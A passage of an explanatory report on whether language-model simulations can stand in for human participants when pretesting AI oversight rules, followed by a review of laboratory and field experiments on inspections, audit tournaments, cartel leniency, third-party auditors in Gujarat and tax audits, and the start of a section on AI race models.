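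GPT-5-mini was uninformative for a different reason. Outside the common-value auctions, it bid so close to the equilibrium that there were almost no errors to rank. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of working through the rising prices, so it produced no bids. Llama-3-8B made large errors and ranked the settings in the opposite order from people. Playing well or badly is therefore not enough to make a model a good substitute for people.

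GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from August 2025, and there appears to be no published rerun of the ordering test on models released in 2026. Models that reason at length may behave more like GPT-5-mini than GPT-4o, in which case they would be informative only where the equilibrium is hard to find. GPT-5-mini's errors of 15% and 30% in the common-value auctions suggest that such cases exist. The equilibrium under many oversight rules is probably at least as hard to find, but nobody knows whether a newer model's errors under those rules would resemble people's.

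### Markets with newer models

Researchers have tested 2026 models in a different institution, the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Smith's 1962 experiments with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven buyers had values between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs in the same range. Supply met demand at a price of $2.00 and six trades, but each trader knew only its own value or cost. The program picked a trader at random up to 300 times per round, and that trader could improve on the best offer so far or accept one from the other side.

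In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The model figures are averages over ten runs.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 83% | 72% |
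| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 47% | 67% |

By the last round, prices in the human markets were typically about 7 cents from $2.00. In the best of the model markets, they were about 23 cents away, and Gemini's prices never settled. GPT-5.4's markets averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round instead of six. Its traders kept improving their offers one cent at a time and rarely accepted an offer from the other side, so many rounds ended before they had made a deal.

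The human figures appear to come from a single session, which makes them an uncertain benchmark. Struski and colleagues also acknowledge that a higher limit on turns could have produced more trades. But the penny-by-penny bidding points to a real difference between models and volunteers, because models can haggle over single cents without using up the time and patience it would take a person. As in the auctions, the more capable model was the worse substitute, although the study was not designed to test the effect of model size.

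A market for expert services is closer to auditing, because the customer often can't judge what the expert has done. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets of this kind with a human experiment from 2011. Participation was higher in the simulated markets, often nearly universal, but a few experts got a much larger share of the business than in the human markets. Some simulated customers kept going back to experts even though they would have earned more by staying out of the market. A simulated audit market with the same faults would overstate how much business goes to a few auditors and understate how readily dissatisfied clients leave.

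### The simulator has rules of its own

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four simulated buyers and four sellers the same values, costs and goals under five sets of trading rules. The traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade in a call market, where everyone submits a price at once and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. They achieved 71.5% in a continuous double auction, about 66% in markets where only one side posts prices, and 56.4% when bargaining in random pairs.

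The rules also changed which model did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% efficiency in the call market but only 35.2% in the double auction, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% and 81.4%, respectively. A researcher who tested both models in only one market and chose the better performer would therefore choose a different model depending on the market.

Simulated participants respond to rules, which is encouraging because pretests are meant to compare rules. But a simulator also contains rules that nobody intends to test, such as who meets whom, who acts first and what each participant can see. For example, two studies describe their market as a continuous double auction but handle turns differently. Chupilkin gave each trader one turn per period, so nobody could haggle a cent at a time, and GPT-5 reached 89.1% efficiency. Struski and colleagues allowed up to 300 turns, and GPT-5.4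 averaged 53%. The models and values also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turns.

The results of a simulated audit regime might depend heavily on whether developers see one another's audit results before they hire auditors. A researcher comparing auditors chosen by developers with assigned auditors should therefore repeat the comparison with different timing and information. Chupilkin did not run the same markets with people, so the study can't show whether the simulated differences are too large or too small.

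### From resemblance to statistical correction

Most researchers justify simulated participants by showing that they resemble people in some known case. They may check whether an effect has the right sign or ask judges to tell human and simulated answers apart. Hullman and colleagues describe the largest such comparison, which covered 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human experiments had found none. A regulator who relied on such participants would therefore find that many useless rules seemed to work.

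Maresca's study of prediction markets is an example of a pretest based on informal resemblance. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Prices tend to be less accurate for distant events, because traders don't want to tie up their money for years. Two large platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, have begun paying interest on open positions, but too recently for anyone to measure the effect on long-term contracts. Maresca therefore simulated traders with language models, varying the time horizon and whether positions earned interest. In the simulation, interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy caused by the long horizon and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

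The pricing bias from the longer horizon was only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in an earlier study of real markets. Maresca suggests that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The simulated traders may also have been more rational than real ones, and the simulation can't distinguish between the two explanations. Economic theory also predicts that interest helps, so that finding is easier to believe than the exact size of the effect.

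A model can match human responses on average and still miss the effect an experiment is meant to measure. Suppose 50% of human auditors report a defect when developers choose them, and 70% do so when a lottery assigns them. A model that predicts 60% in both cases is right on average and off by only 10 points in each, but it misses the entire effect of the assignment rule. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labeled cases with 90% accuracy, but a standard analysis of its labels was biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

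Statistical correction uses a sample of real people to remove such errors. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

H − λ(M₁ − M₂).

H is the average result for the human participants. M₁ is the model's average prediction for the same participants, and M₂ is its average prediction for a much larger simulated group. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the model's predictions, to make the estimate as precise as possible.

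Suppose 100 people play auditors, each with a case drawn at random from a large pool, and 60% report the defect. The model predicts 75% for the same 100 cases and 80% for 10,000 others from the pool. It overestimates how often auditors report, but this error affects both predictions and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The model predicts less reporting for the 100 cases than for the others, which hints that their defects happened to be more tempting to hide than usual. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 60 − (75 − 80) = 65%. With λ = 0.4, it is 62%. If the model's predictions carried no information, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 60%.

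The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual choices. With a very large simulated group and the best λ, a sample of n people is worth about

n / (1 − r²)

people, where r is the correlation between the predictions and the actual choices. A correlation of 0.35 makes 100 people worth about 114. To make them worth 200, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

In practice, adding simulated responses to human data has produced small gains. In one study that Hullman and colleagues report, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the combination was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. A study of two social surveys found gains of up to 14%. For an experiment with 100 participants, that is equivalent to recruiting 14 more, who would cost about $500 at the $36 average that volunteers earned in the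 2007 package-bidding experiment. For most laboratory tests, recruiting the extra participants would be simpler than simulating them.

Correction is also harder for institutions than for surveys. The method assumes independent observations, and in the Medicare experiment each group of bidders counted as one observation, so a researcher correcting a simulated market price would have had only four human results. And the method can't correct predictions about a rule that nobody has tried on people.

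For untried rules, Shah and colleagues recommend using simulated participants only for screening. The researcher runs many designs on several models, ranks the designs, and tests the best few with human participants. Hullman and colleagues agree that screening avoids the strict conditions for replacing people, but they warn that the rankings will be coarser than they look. In one set of four simulated experiments, the models got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

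Screening can also reject good designs, and these mistakes go unnoticed because nobody tests the rejected designs on people. A regulator could check for such mistakes by including one or two low-ranked designs in the laboratory stage.

### Memorized experiments

A model may reproduce the results of a classic experiment because they were in its training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, of which only one tested models on new scenarios. If a model has memorized the results, its success is weak evidence of how it would behave under a new audit rule.

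According to Maresca, Horton tested the memorization objection by translating the instructions, swapping the products in the stories and writing prompts intended to reverse the known results, and the models' behavior stayed consistent. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a newer study in which models' predictions of experimental effects could remain accurate for work published after their training data ended. The auction results also count against simple copying, because a model that repeated the published findings would have bid too high in second-price auctions. This evidence makes pure memorization unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that familiarity with the experiments improves the models' match with human results.

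Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve the textbook solution to a game. People can't fully work out a game, so their choices deviate from theory in systematic ways, whereas a model that has seen the solution retrieves it directly. Teo proposes testing this by rewording a game and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bids fit this account, but other evidence doesn't. Auction theory textbooks cover first-price auctions, yet GPT-4o's error in them was still 28%. Teo's table of earlier studies includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The textbook solution is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were.

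Most proposed rules for AI oversight are too new for a model to have memorized experiments on them. But without human experiments, researchers can't check whether the model behaves realistically.

### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a prompt or to the model's temperature setting can change the results. GPT-4o's error in the second-price auction with independent values ranged from 8.7% to 14.8% across three temperatures, with the same rules and values. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models struggle with minor rephrasings. Saxena and colleagues note that the effects of personas, which researchers add to make answers more varied, can also depend on their exact wording.

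Some sensitivity to wording is realistic, because people respond to wording too. They respond to the clock description, for example, so a model that ignored it would be a worse substitute for them. Sensitivity is a problem when people don't share it, as with Gemini's move in the opposite direction. Not all results depend on wording, however. Saxena and colleagues' main results held when they reworded a question about household spending, told models to act like a human and varied the background instructions.

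A company that wanted to show that an audit rule would backfire could also try hundreds of versions of a prompt and publish only the one that gave the desired answer. It could do the same with human experiments, but each attempt would cost much more. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring researchers to register their prompts and models in advance and report the results for all of them.

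### Too little variation

The people that language models simulate resemble one another too closely, even with models released in 2026. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with records of people playing economic games and answering personality surveys. Averaged over nine tasks, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 53% of the human figure for Claude Opus 5, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

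Low variation among simulated participants matters for oversight because a few unusual participants can cause most of the harm. Suppose auditors differ in how likely detection must be before they report a defect, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the regulator catches 10% of hidden defects, about one auditor in 21 will hide them. Among simulated auditors with the same average but 60% of the standard deviation, about one in 370 would.

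Some tests of realism give higher scores to models whose answers vary too little. One such test draws a model's answer and a person's answer at random, and counts a win for the model if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B. A model that always answers A wins 40% of the time, but a randomly chosen person taking the model's place wins only 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. The model therefore scores higher than a real person would, even though its answers don't vary at all.

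Saxena and colleagues compared the whole spread of language models' answers with that of human answers. On questions about how households would respond to a change in earnings, all but two of the language models matched the human spread less well than a program that picked among the seven options at random. They also tested decision models, a new kind of AI model that gives a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In a spending survey, a set of economic games and a job-choice experiment, the four leading decision models came closer to the human spread than the language models did, and they were much faster. In the games, however, the language models were better at picking the most typical human answer.

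The job-choice experiment is the most relevant to testing fines. As the pay gap between a standard job and a flexible one changed, the share of human applicants who chose the flexible job shifted gradually, whereas language models switched abruptly at a certain gap. A simulated fine could therefore appear to deter no one up to some level and everyone above it. The decision models reproduced the gradual change. But Saxena and colleagues tested single choices, so it is uncertain whether these models would behave realistically in a market where participants keep responding to one another.

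Training on human data is another remedy. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it ranked 18th of 20 at predicting what individuals would do. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on broader behavioral data, which improved the match with the spread of human answers by 46% to 63% but individual predictions by only 4% to 12%. Matching the spread more closely may be enough to estimate how many auditors would hide a defect, but a simulation must also predict how the same auditor responds when the rule changes.

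People also vary because some don't pay attention. In the original job-choice experiment, an estimated 25% to 30% of applicants chose at random, whereas nearly all the models did so less than 10% of the time. A reporting rule that works only if everyone reads it carefully could therefore work in a simulation but fail with human staff.

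## Laboratory experiments on inspections, audits and whistleblowing

AI regulators can't directly see the conduct they oversee. A regulator can learn whether a developer skipped a safety test only by paying someone to check, and the developer decides whether to skip it partly by guessing how often anyone will. In an auction, bidders hide what a license or a wheelchair contract is worth to them, but the auctioneer sees everything they do. Economists have studied hidden conduct in the laboratory with volunteers playing thieves, polluters, tax evaders and price-fixing firms. These roles are far from running an AI company, but the games, unlike auctions, have the same basic structure as an audit regime.

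### The inspection game

Suppose skipping a test saves a developer k. An inspection costs the regulator c and always uncovers any violation. Catching a violation averts harm worth H, and the developer pays a fine F, where F > k and H > c.

If the regulator always inspected, the developer would always comply, and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the regulator never inspected, the developer would always violate, and inspecting would pay. Neither side can settle on one action, so in equilibrium both act unpredictably. A player is willing to do this only if both of its options are equally good. For the developer, this means an inspection rate p at which k − pF = 0. For the regulator, it means a violation rate v at which vH − c = 0. Therefore

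p = k/F and v = c/H.

Suppose a violation saves a developer $10 million and causes $20 million in harm. The fine is $50 million, and an inspection costs $2 million. The regulator then inspects 20% of the time, and developers violate 10% of the time.

The fine does not appear in the formula for violations. If the government doubles it to $100 million, half as many inspections give developers the same expected fine, so inspections fall to 10% and violations stay at 10%. To reduce violations, the government has to change the regulator's incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection, for example, halves the violation rate.

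The prediction changes if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it inspects slightly more than 20% of the time, violations are unprofitable, and the only cost is about $0.4 million per developer for inspections. Without commitment, the expected cost is $2 million per developer, with $0.4 million for inspections and $1.6 million for harm. A higher fine also helps a committed regulator. With a $100 million fine, it can deter everyone by inspecting just over 10% of the time.

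AI laws resemble both models. Illinois fixes the inspection rate by requiring yearly audits. The European Commission decides when to evaluate an AI model, so a higher maximum fine could lead to fewer evaluations instead of fewer violations. Yearly audits still leave open how thorough each audit is, so the same inspection game can arise over thoroughness.

### How people play it

Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen compared fines with bonuses in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). In their game, the inspecting side collects the fine from violators and pays the bonus to people it finds complying. This changes the theory, because the fine now gives the inspector a reason to look and the bonus a reason not to. With a bonus B, the violation rate becomes

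v = (c + B) / (H + B).

In the example above, a $5 million bonus for compliance would raise violations from 10% to 28%. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, as theory predicts for this version, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. A later study, *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), let inspectors choose whether to punish or reward the same person over many rounds. Rewards did as well as sanctions in some conditions and better in others. This is mildly encouraging for proposals to reward AI developers for clean audits, for example with faster approval. But a regulator does not pay for faster approval with its own money, so it would have less reason to avoid inspecting than inspectors had in the 2014 game.

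In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction about fines on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each period, two of them could steal from each other while two inspectors each decided whether to check one of the potential thieves. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 if they caught a thief. The fine was 6 points in 15 periods and 25 points in the other 15, and half the sessions began with the high fine.

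In equilibrium, the theft rate should be 5/10 = 50% under both fines, while the inspection rate should fall from 5/6 = 83% to 5/25 = 20%. The table shows the range covering the middle half of periods in each condition.

| Fine | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| High, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
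| High, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Low, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The higher fine reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which the theory rules out. Early estimates in a set of slides (Rauhut 2006, *Crime and Punishment*) put the drops at 15 percentage points for inspections and 21 for theft.

The results also contradict the commitment model's assumption that people simply weigh the gain against the expected fine. If they did, everyone would have stolen at the low fine, when a theft gained 5 points and lost 3 to 4 in fines on average, and no one would have stolen at the high fine, when the average loss was at least 7 points. Actual behavior changed much more gradually. Rauhut and Junker reproduced it with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance, and conclude that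 punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational.

That conclusion may be too strong. According to the slides, inspectors' points were worth two cents each, so an inspector could gain or lose only ten cents in a period, while a thief risked up to €2. Inspectors with so little at stake may not have bothered to adjust. Fifteen periods may also be too few to reach an equilibrium. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) found that people learned only slowly in this game. A regulator and a developer who face each other for a decade could end up behaving more as the theory predicts than the students did.

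The experimental evidence is stronger for the other half of the theory, that violations depend on the inspector's incentives. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) raised the reward for catching thieves in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, which it does not predict. Together, the experiments suggest that higher fines for AI developers would probably deter some violations, but that part of the effect could be lost if regulators respond by inspecting less. Giving a regulator cheaper inspections or better reasons to inspect looks like the safer choice, since both the theory and the data suggest that this reduces violations.

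### Inspectors who aren't paid for catching anyone

The Leipzig inspectors earned money by catching thieves, which public officials usually don't. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found that enforcers without this reward may react to higher fines in the opposite way to the inspectors. Their online experiment put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. A second, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, paying more for a higher probability and earning nothing from a catch. The enforcer, the third member or a random draw set the fine at between 100 and 1,900 points.

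Enforcers monitored more at higher fines when a person had chosen the fine, but not when the computer had drawn it. They may have read a high fine as a sign that the offense was serious, or felt responsible for following through. The inspection game's prediction that high fines reduce inspections seems to depend on what motivates the inspector. It may therefore fit a cost-conscious private verifier better than government evaluators like those the SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies.

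The potential takers did not notice the extra monitoring. They saw the fine but not the detection probability, and Friehe and colleagues paid them for guessing the probability correctly at each level of the fine. Their average guess was the same at every level. The chance of detection affects whether taking is profitable, because anyone caught had to return the 1,500 points and pay the fine. At a fine of 1,900, taking is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 1,500/3,400, or 44%. At a fine of 100, it is profitable even if the chance is 85%.

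Illinois and the EU have published maximum fines for AI developers, but outsiders cannot easily see how thorough an auditor is. If developers reason as these participants did, raising the maximum fine will not convince them that inspections are more thorough, so regulators should publish how often and how deeply they inspect. Unlike participants in a one-shot game, however, developers have lawyers who track enforcement and would see a record of past cases.

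### Promises to inspect

A regulator that has deterred every violation finds nothing when it inspects, so it has a reason to announce a high inspection rate and then skip the inspections. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, compared an agency that could commit to its announcement with one that could not. They also tested a two-step procedure in which the agency could first measure the total pollution in an area and then decide whether to inspect individual firms. This procedure raised efficiency overall, but by less than expected when the agency could not commit.

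An AI regulator could copy this procedure by tracking incidents across the industry before choosing which developers to inspect. The comparison is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a low incident count may be a poor measure of the danger developers are creating.

In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) proposes a theoretical remedy in which the government delegates audits to a manager paid by a simple formula based on public totals. This gives the manager a reason to carry out audits that the government would be tempted to skip, and the outcome can be as good as under full commitment. Private verifiers could play this role for AI if their pay depended on the work done rather than on keeping the developer as a client.

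Commitment is also a problem for industries that regulate themselves. According to *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, a self-regulating body may announce stricter rules than it enforces, and the result can be a bad equilibrium in which it leaves all oversight to the government. Laboratory tests supported the paper's model. The proposed remedy is a modest one in which the government checks that the body enforces the rules it announced. The Illinois audits will similarly check whether AI developers follow their published frameworks, but they can't stop a developer from promising less.

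### Inspecting the firms that look worst

Regulators with few inspectors can use them more effectively by choosing targets well. In an audit tournament, the regulator compares firms with one another and is more likely to inspect those that seem to be hiding the most. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops and tests two schemes of this type. *Regulatory performance of audit tournaments and compliance observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2016) compares an audit tournament with random inspections.

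An invented example shows why a tournament can work without extra inspections. Firms pay $1 for every ton of pollution they report, and a firm caught hiding u tons pays a fine of $0.10 × u². The regulator can inspect a quarter of the firms. Under random inspection, hiding one more ton raises a firm's expected fine by 0.25 × $0.20u. At 20 tons this equals the $1 the firm saves by not reporting that ton, so each firm hides 20.

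Suppose that in the tournament, a firm that hides as much as its rivals has a 25% chance of being inspected, and each ton it hides beyond that raises the chance by five percentage points. At 10 hidden tons, hiding one more adds 50 cents to the expected fine because the fine itself is larger. It also adds five points to the chance of paying the $10 fine on the first 10 tons, which adds another 50 cents. Each firm therefore stops at 10 tons. Because all the firms hide the same amount, each still faces a 25% chance of inspection, and the regulator's budget hasn't changed.

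But the tournament does not make firms pollute less. A firm can always report an extra ton and pay $1, so its emissions depend on the charge, and the tournament affects only how much of them it reports. According to *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021), the two earlier studies found that the tournament made reports more truthful without changing actual emissions or increasing the number of audits. In an earlier version of their study, however, Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2015) note that most participants still misreported in most periods. Letting participants see who had complied made no significant difference.

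In their own experiment with 131 people, Goeschl and colleagues again found more truthful reporting under competitive audits. In the published version, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà also examined whether actual emissions met the regulator's target. Unlike random audits, competitive audits could use what firms knew about one another's emissions.

Tournaments could help an agency that has few evaluators to divide among developers. The agency might compare the safety incidents each developer reports with an outside estimate and send evaluators where the gap is largest. The experiments suggest that this would produce more complete incident reports, but not necessarily safer models.

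There are so few leading AI developers that they might also collude. In the example, firms each save $10 after expected fines if they all hide 20 tons, but only $7.50 if they all hide 10. They would all gain by agreeing to hide more, since none would then stand out. Such an agreement is hard to sustain among fifty firms but easier among five that meet regularly, so a pretest should let participants communicate.

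A regulator can also compare a firm with its own past. In Winston Harrington's scheme, a firm caught violating moves into a group that faces more inspections and higher fines, and it can return by complying. The threat of being moved adds to the penalty for a violation, so the lenient group needs few inspections. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in *An experimental study of compliance and leverage in auditing and regulatory enforcement*. As in Leipzig, compliance responded less sharply to changes in the rules than the model predicts. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015) combined the two ideas in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, which tested a tournament whose losers face more audits in future. Lighter oversight for AI developers with good records would follow the same logic, but a developer's clean record with one AI model may be poor evidence about a more capable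 successor.

### Paying informants

Insiders can reveal a violation without an inspection. Competition authorities encourage this by offering leniency, which is a reduced fine for a member of a price-fixing cartel who reports it. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, studied such policies with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome.

Participants played competing firms in pairs, each choosing a price from 0 to 12. Each firm earned 100 points per period if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But a firm that charged 7 while its rival charged 9 earned 296 and left the rival with 20. Before choosing prices, the two could agree to talk about them, which counted as forming a cartel.

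In one treatment cartels were legal. In the others, the authority had a 10% chance of detecting a cartel each period and fined each member 200 points. Members could also report the cartel. With fines alone, the informant still paid the full fine. Under leniency, a sole informant paid nothing, and under the reward policy a sole informant also received the other member's fine. Members could report either before or after their partner saw their price.

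| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of periods with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Share of cartels reported, per period | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Fines reduced the number of cartels, and leniency reduced it further. But customers care about prices, and fines alone raised them slightly, while leniency only brought them back to where they were without any law. The cartels that survived were more stable and charged more.

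With fines alone, cartel members reported to the authority to punish partners who cheated. When a partner broke the agreement, 29% of those cheated reported the cartel, even though they lost 200 points as well. To test whether the threat of being reported kept prices high, Bigoni and colleagues ran the fines treatment again without the option to report. The average cartel price in the Rome sessions fell from 5.03 to 3.55. Cheated members reported at least as often when they knew they would never meet the partner again, so many seem to have wanted revenge more than to deter future cheating.

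Rewards changed members' incentives because a member who undercut the partner and reported at once could earn 296 + 200 = 496 points in a single period. Members reported 118 of 120 cartels in the same period the cartels formed. Many participants apparently set up cartels just to betray them. No pair took turns collecting the reward, although real firms with more time to plan might.

Field researchers can't observe undetected cartels. Bigoni and colleagues cite indirect estimates by Nathan Miller that the US leniency policy raised detection and reduced cartel formation, which matches the laboratory results. A similar study of the EU's 1996 program found no significant increase in deterrence. Neither study could measure the effect on prices, so the experiment's most troubling result has not been tested directly in the field.

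For AI, the closest use of leniency would be among developers that have jointly agreed to evade a safety rule. The experiment is a reason not to judge such a policy by the number of reports, since the violations that survive it may be worse. It is less informative about rewards for employees, which whistleblower advocates usually have in mind. The participants were offenders who risked a fine of one euro, whereas an employee has often done nothing wrong and risks a career by speaking up. Participants also couldn't make false accusations, because the computer recorded whether a cartel existed, so the experiment can't show how many false reports a reward would attract.

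Illinois will instead require companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that companies have a reason to handle misconduct internally and play it down, even where the law requires them to disclose it. Companies that ignore reports made through an internal channel should probably face penalties.

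### The Gujarat auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own, as AI developers would under the Illinois law. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

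In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, and the cuts came mostly from the plants that had been polluting the most.

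By the earlier condition, an auditor stays silent when qF > pL, where F is the next contract and L the license. Random assignment and central payment removed qF, and repeated measurements raised p. The experiment changed all of these together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether random assignment would have achieved much without the checks. A laboratory test that varied only assignment could help separate them. The FRONTIER Act puts the verifier's license at risk but lets the developer choose the verifier. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this choice can corrupt audits on a large scale, but weaker evidence that the threat to the license would fail to prevent it.

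Two features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce for AI. First, technicians could put a probe in the same chimney and take a second reading, so the researchers knew when an auditor had lied. No comparable instrument measures whether a model is safe, and two honest evaluators may disagree. Second, Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so an auditor who lost one client could find others. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so auditors could face more pressure to please each one. If anything, that makes independent assignment more valuable, but it would also be harder to find enough qualified auditors with no ties to any of the developers.

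### Which laboratory findings held up elsewhere

Tax compliance offers a direct comparison between laboratory and real-world behaviour, and the two often differ in how people respond to an audit. In a typical experiment, participants receive income, decide how much to report and face an audit with some probability. The basic economic model treats that probability as fixed and known, so taxpayers learn nothing from an audit and it shouldn't affect what they report next time (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025). In practice, people usually report more after an audit, whereas laboratory participants often report less, according to Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*. One common explanation is that participants feel they won't be audited twice in a row.

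In an earlier version of the paper, Kasper and Rablen (2022) trace the field results to causes that the laboratory game leaves out. In British data, the tax authority learned from the audit what a taxpayer was likely to earn in the following years, which made later evasion riskier. In another study, audited taxpayers came to understand the law better. The laboratory result may correctly describe how people judge probabilities and still be a poor guide to the effects of real audits, which inform the tax authority and taxpayers as well as punish evasion.

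Part of the gap may also come from how good the audits are. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered (*Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*). Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it. This seems relevant to the first audits of AI developers, because a shallow audit could teach a developer what auditors miss. A thorough one would give the auditor knowledge of the company's systems to use the next year. Changing auditors often protects their independence but would lose some of that knowledge.

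Results on bribery have carried over better from the laboratory to the field. Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly, in *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field in Burkina Faso and in Canada* (2013), had people grade exam papers, one of which came with money and a request for a good grade. They ran the task in laboratories in both countries. In Burkina Faso they also ran it as an ordinary grading job, with graders who didn't know they were in an experiment. Several treatment effects had the same direction and statistically indistinguishable sizes in all three settings.

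The difference from the tax case may be due to how much of the real task each experiment kept. The graders did the same work in the laboratory as in the field job, while the tax participants played a game that left out the learning that follows a real audit. An experiment on AI auditors would probably be more informative if participants searched real software for defects instead of clicking a button labeled "inspect". Even then, the incentives would differ, because a grader's bribe is small and comes from a stranger, whereas an AI auditor would be judging a client whose next contract could be worth millions.

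## Experiments and simulations of AI races and AI regulation

Some researchers have designed games about AI developers, in which a developer that slows down to test its model may lose to one that doesn't. The audit and cartel experiments lacked this problem. Much of this work comes from one network. The Anh Han of Teesside University helped develop the standard race model, its extension to punishment and reward, an experiment with volunteers, and a simulation of AI regulation with language models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funded part of the work. The studies therefore share many assumptions, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

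### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two developers who must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs extra and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two also share a smaller income every round, and the faster one gets more of it. A developer who always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and one who works unsafely half the time faces half that risk. Unsafe developers may also be caught in any round and lose that round's income.

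The model does not assume that developers can work out the best strategy. It follows a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and sometimes copy one another. A developer earning f₁ copies one earning f₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β measures how much earnings matter. If β is zero, copying is a coin flip. If it is large, developers almost always copy whoever earns more. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

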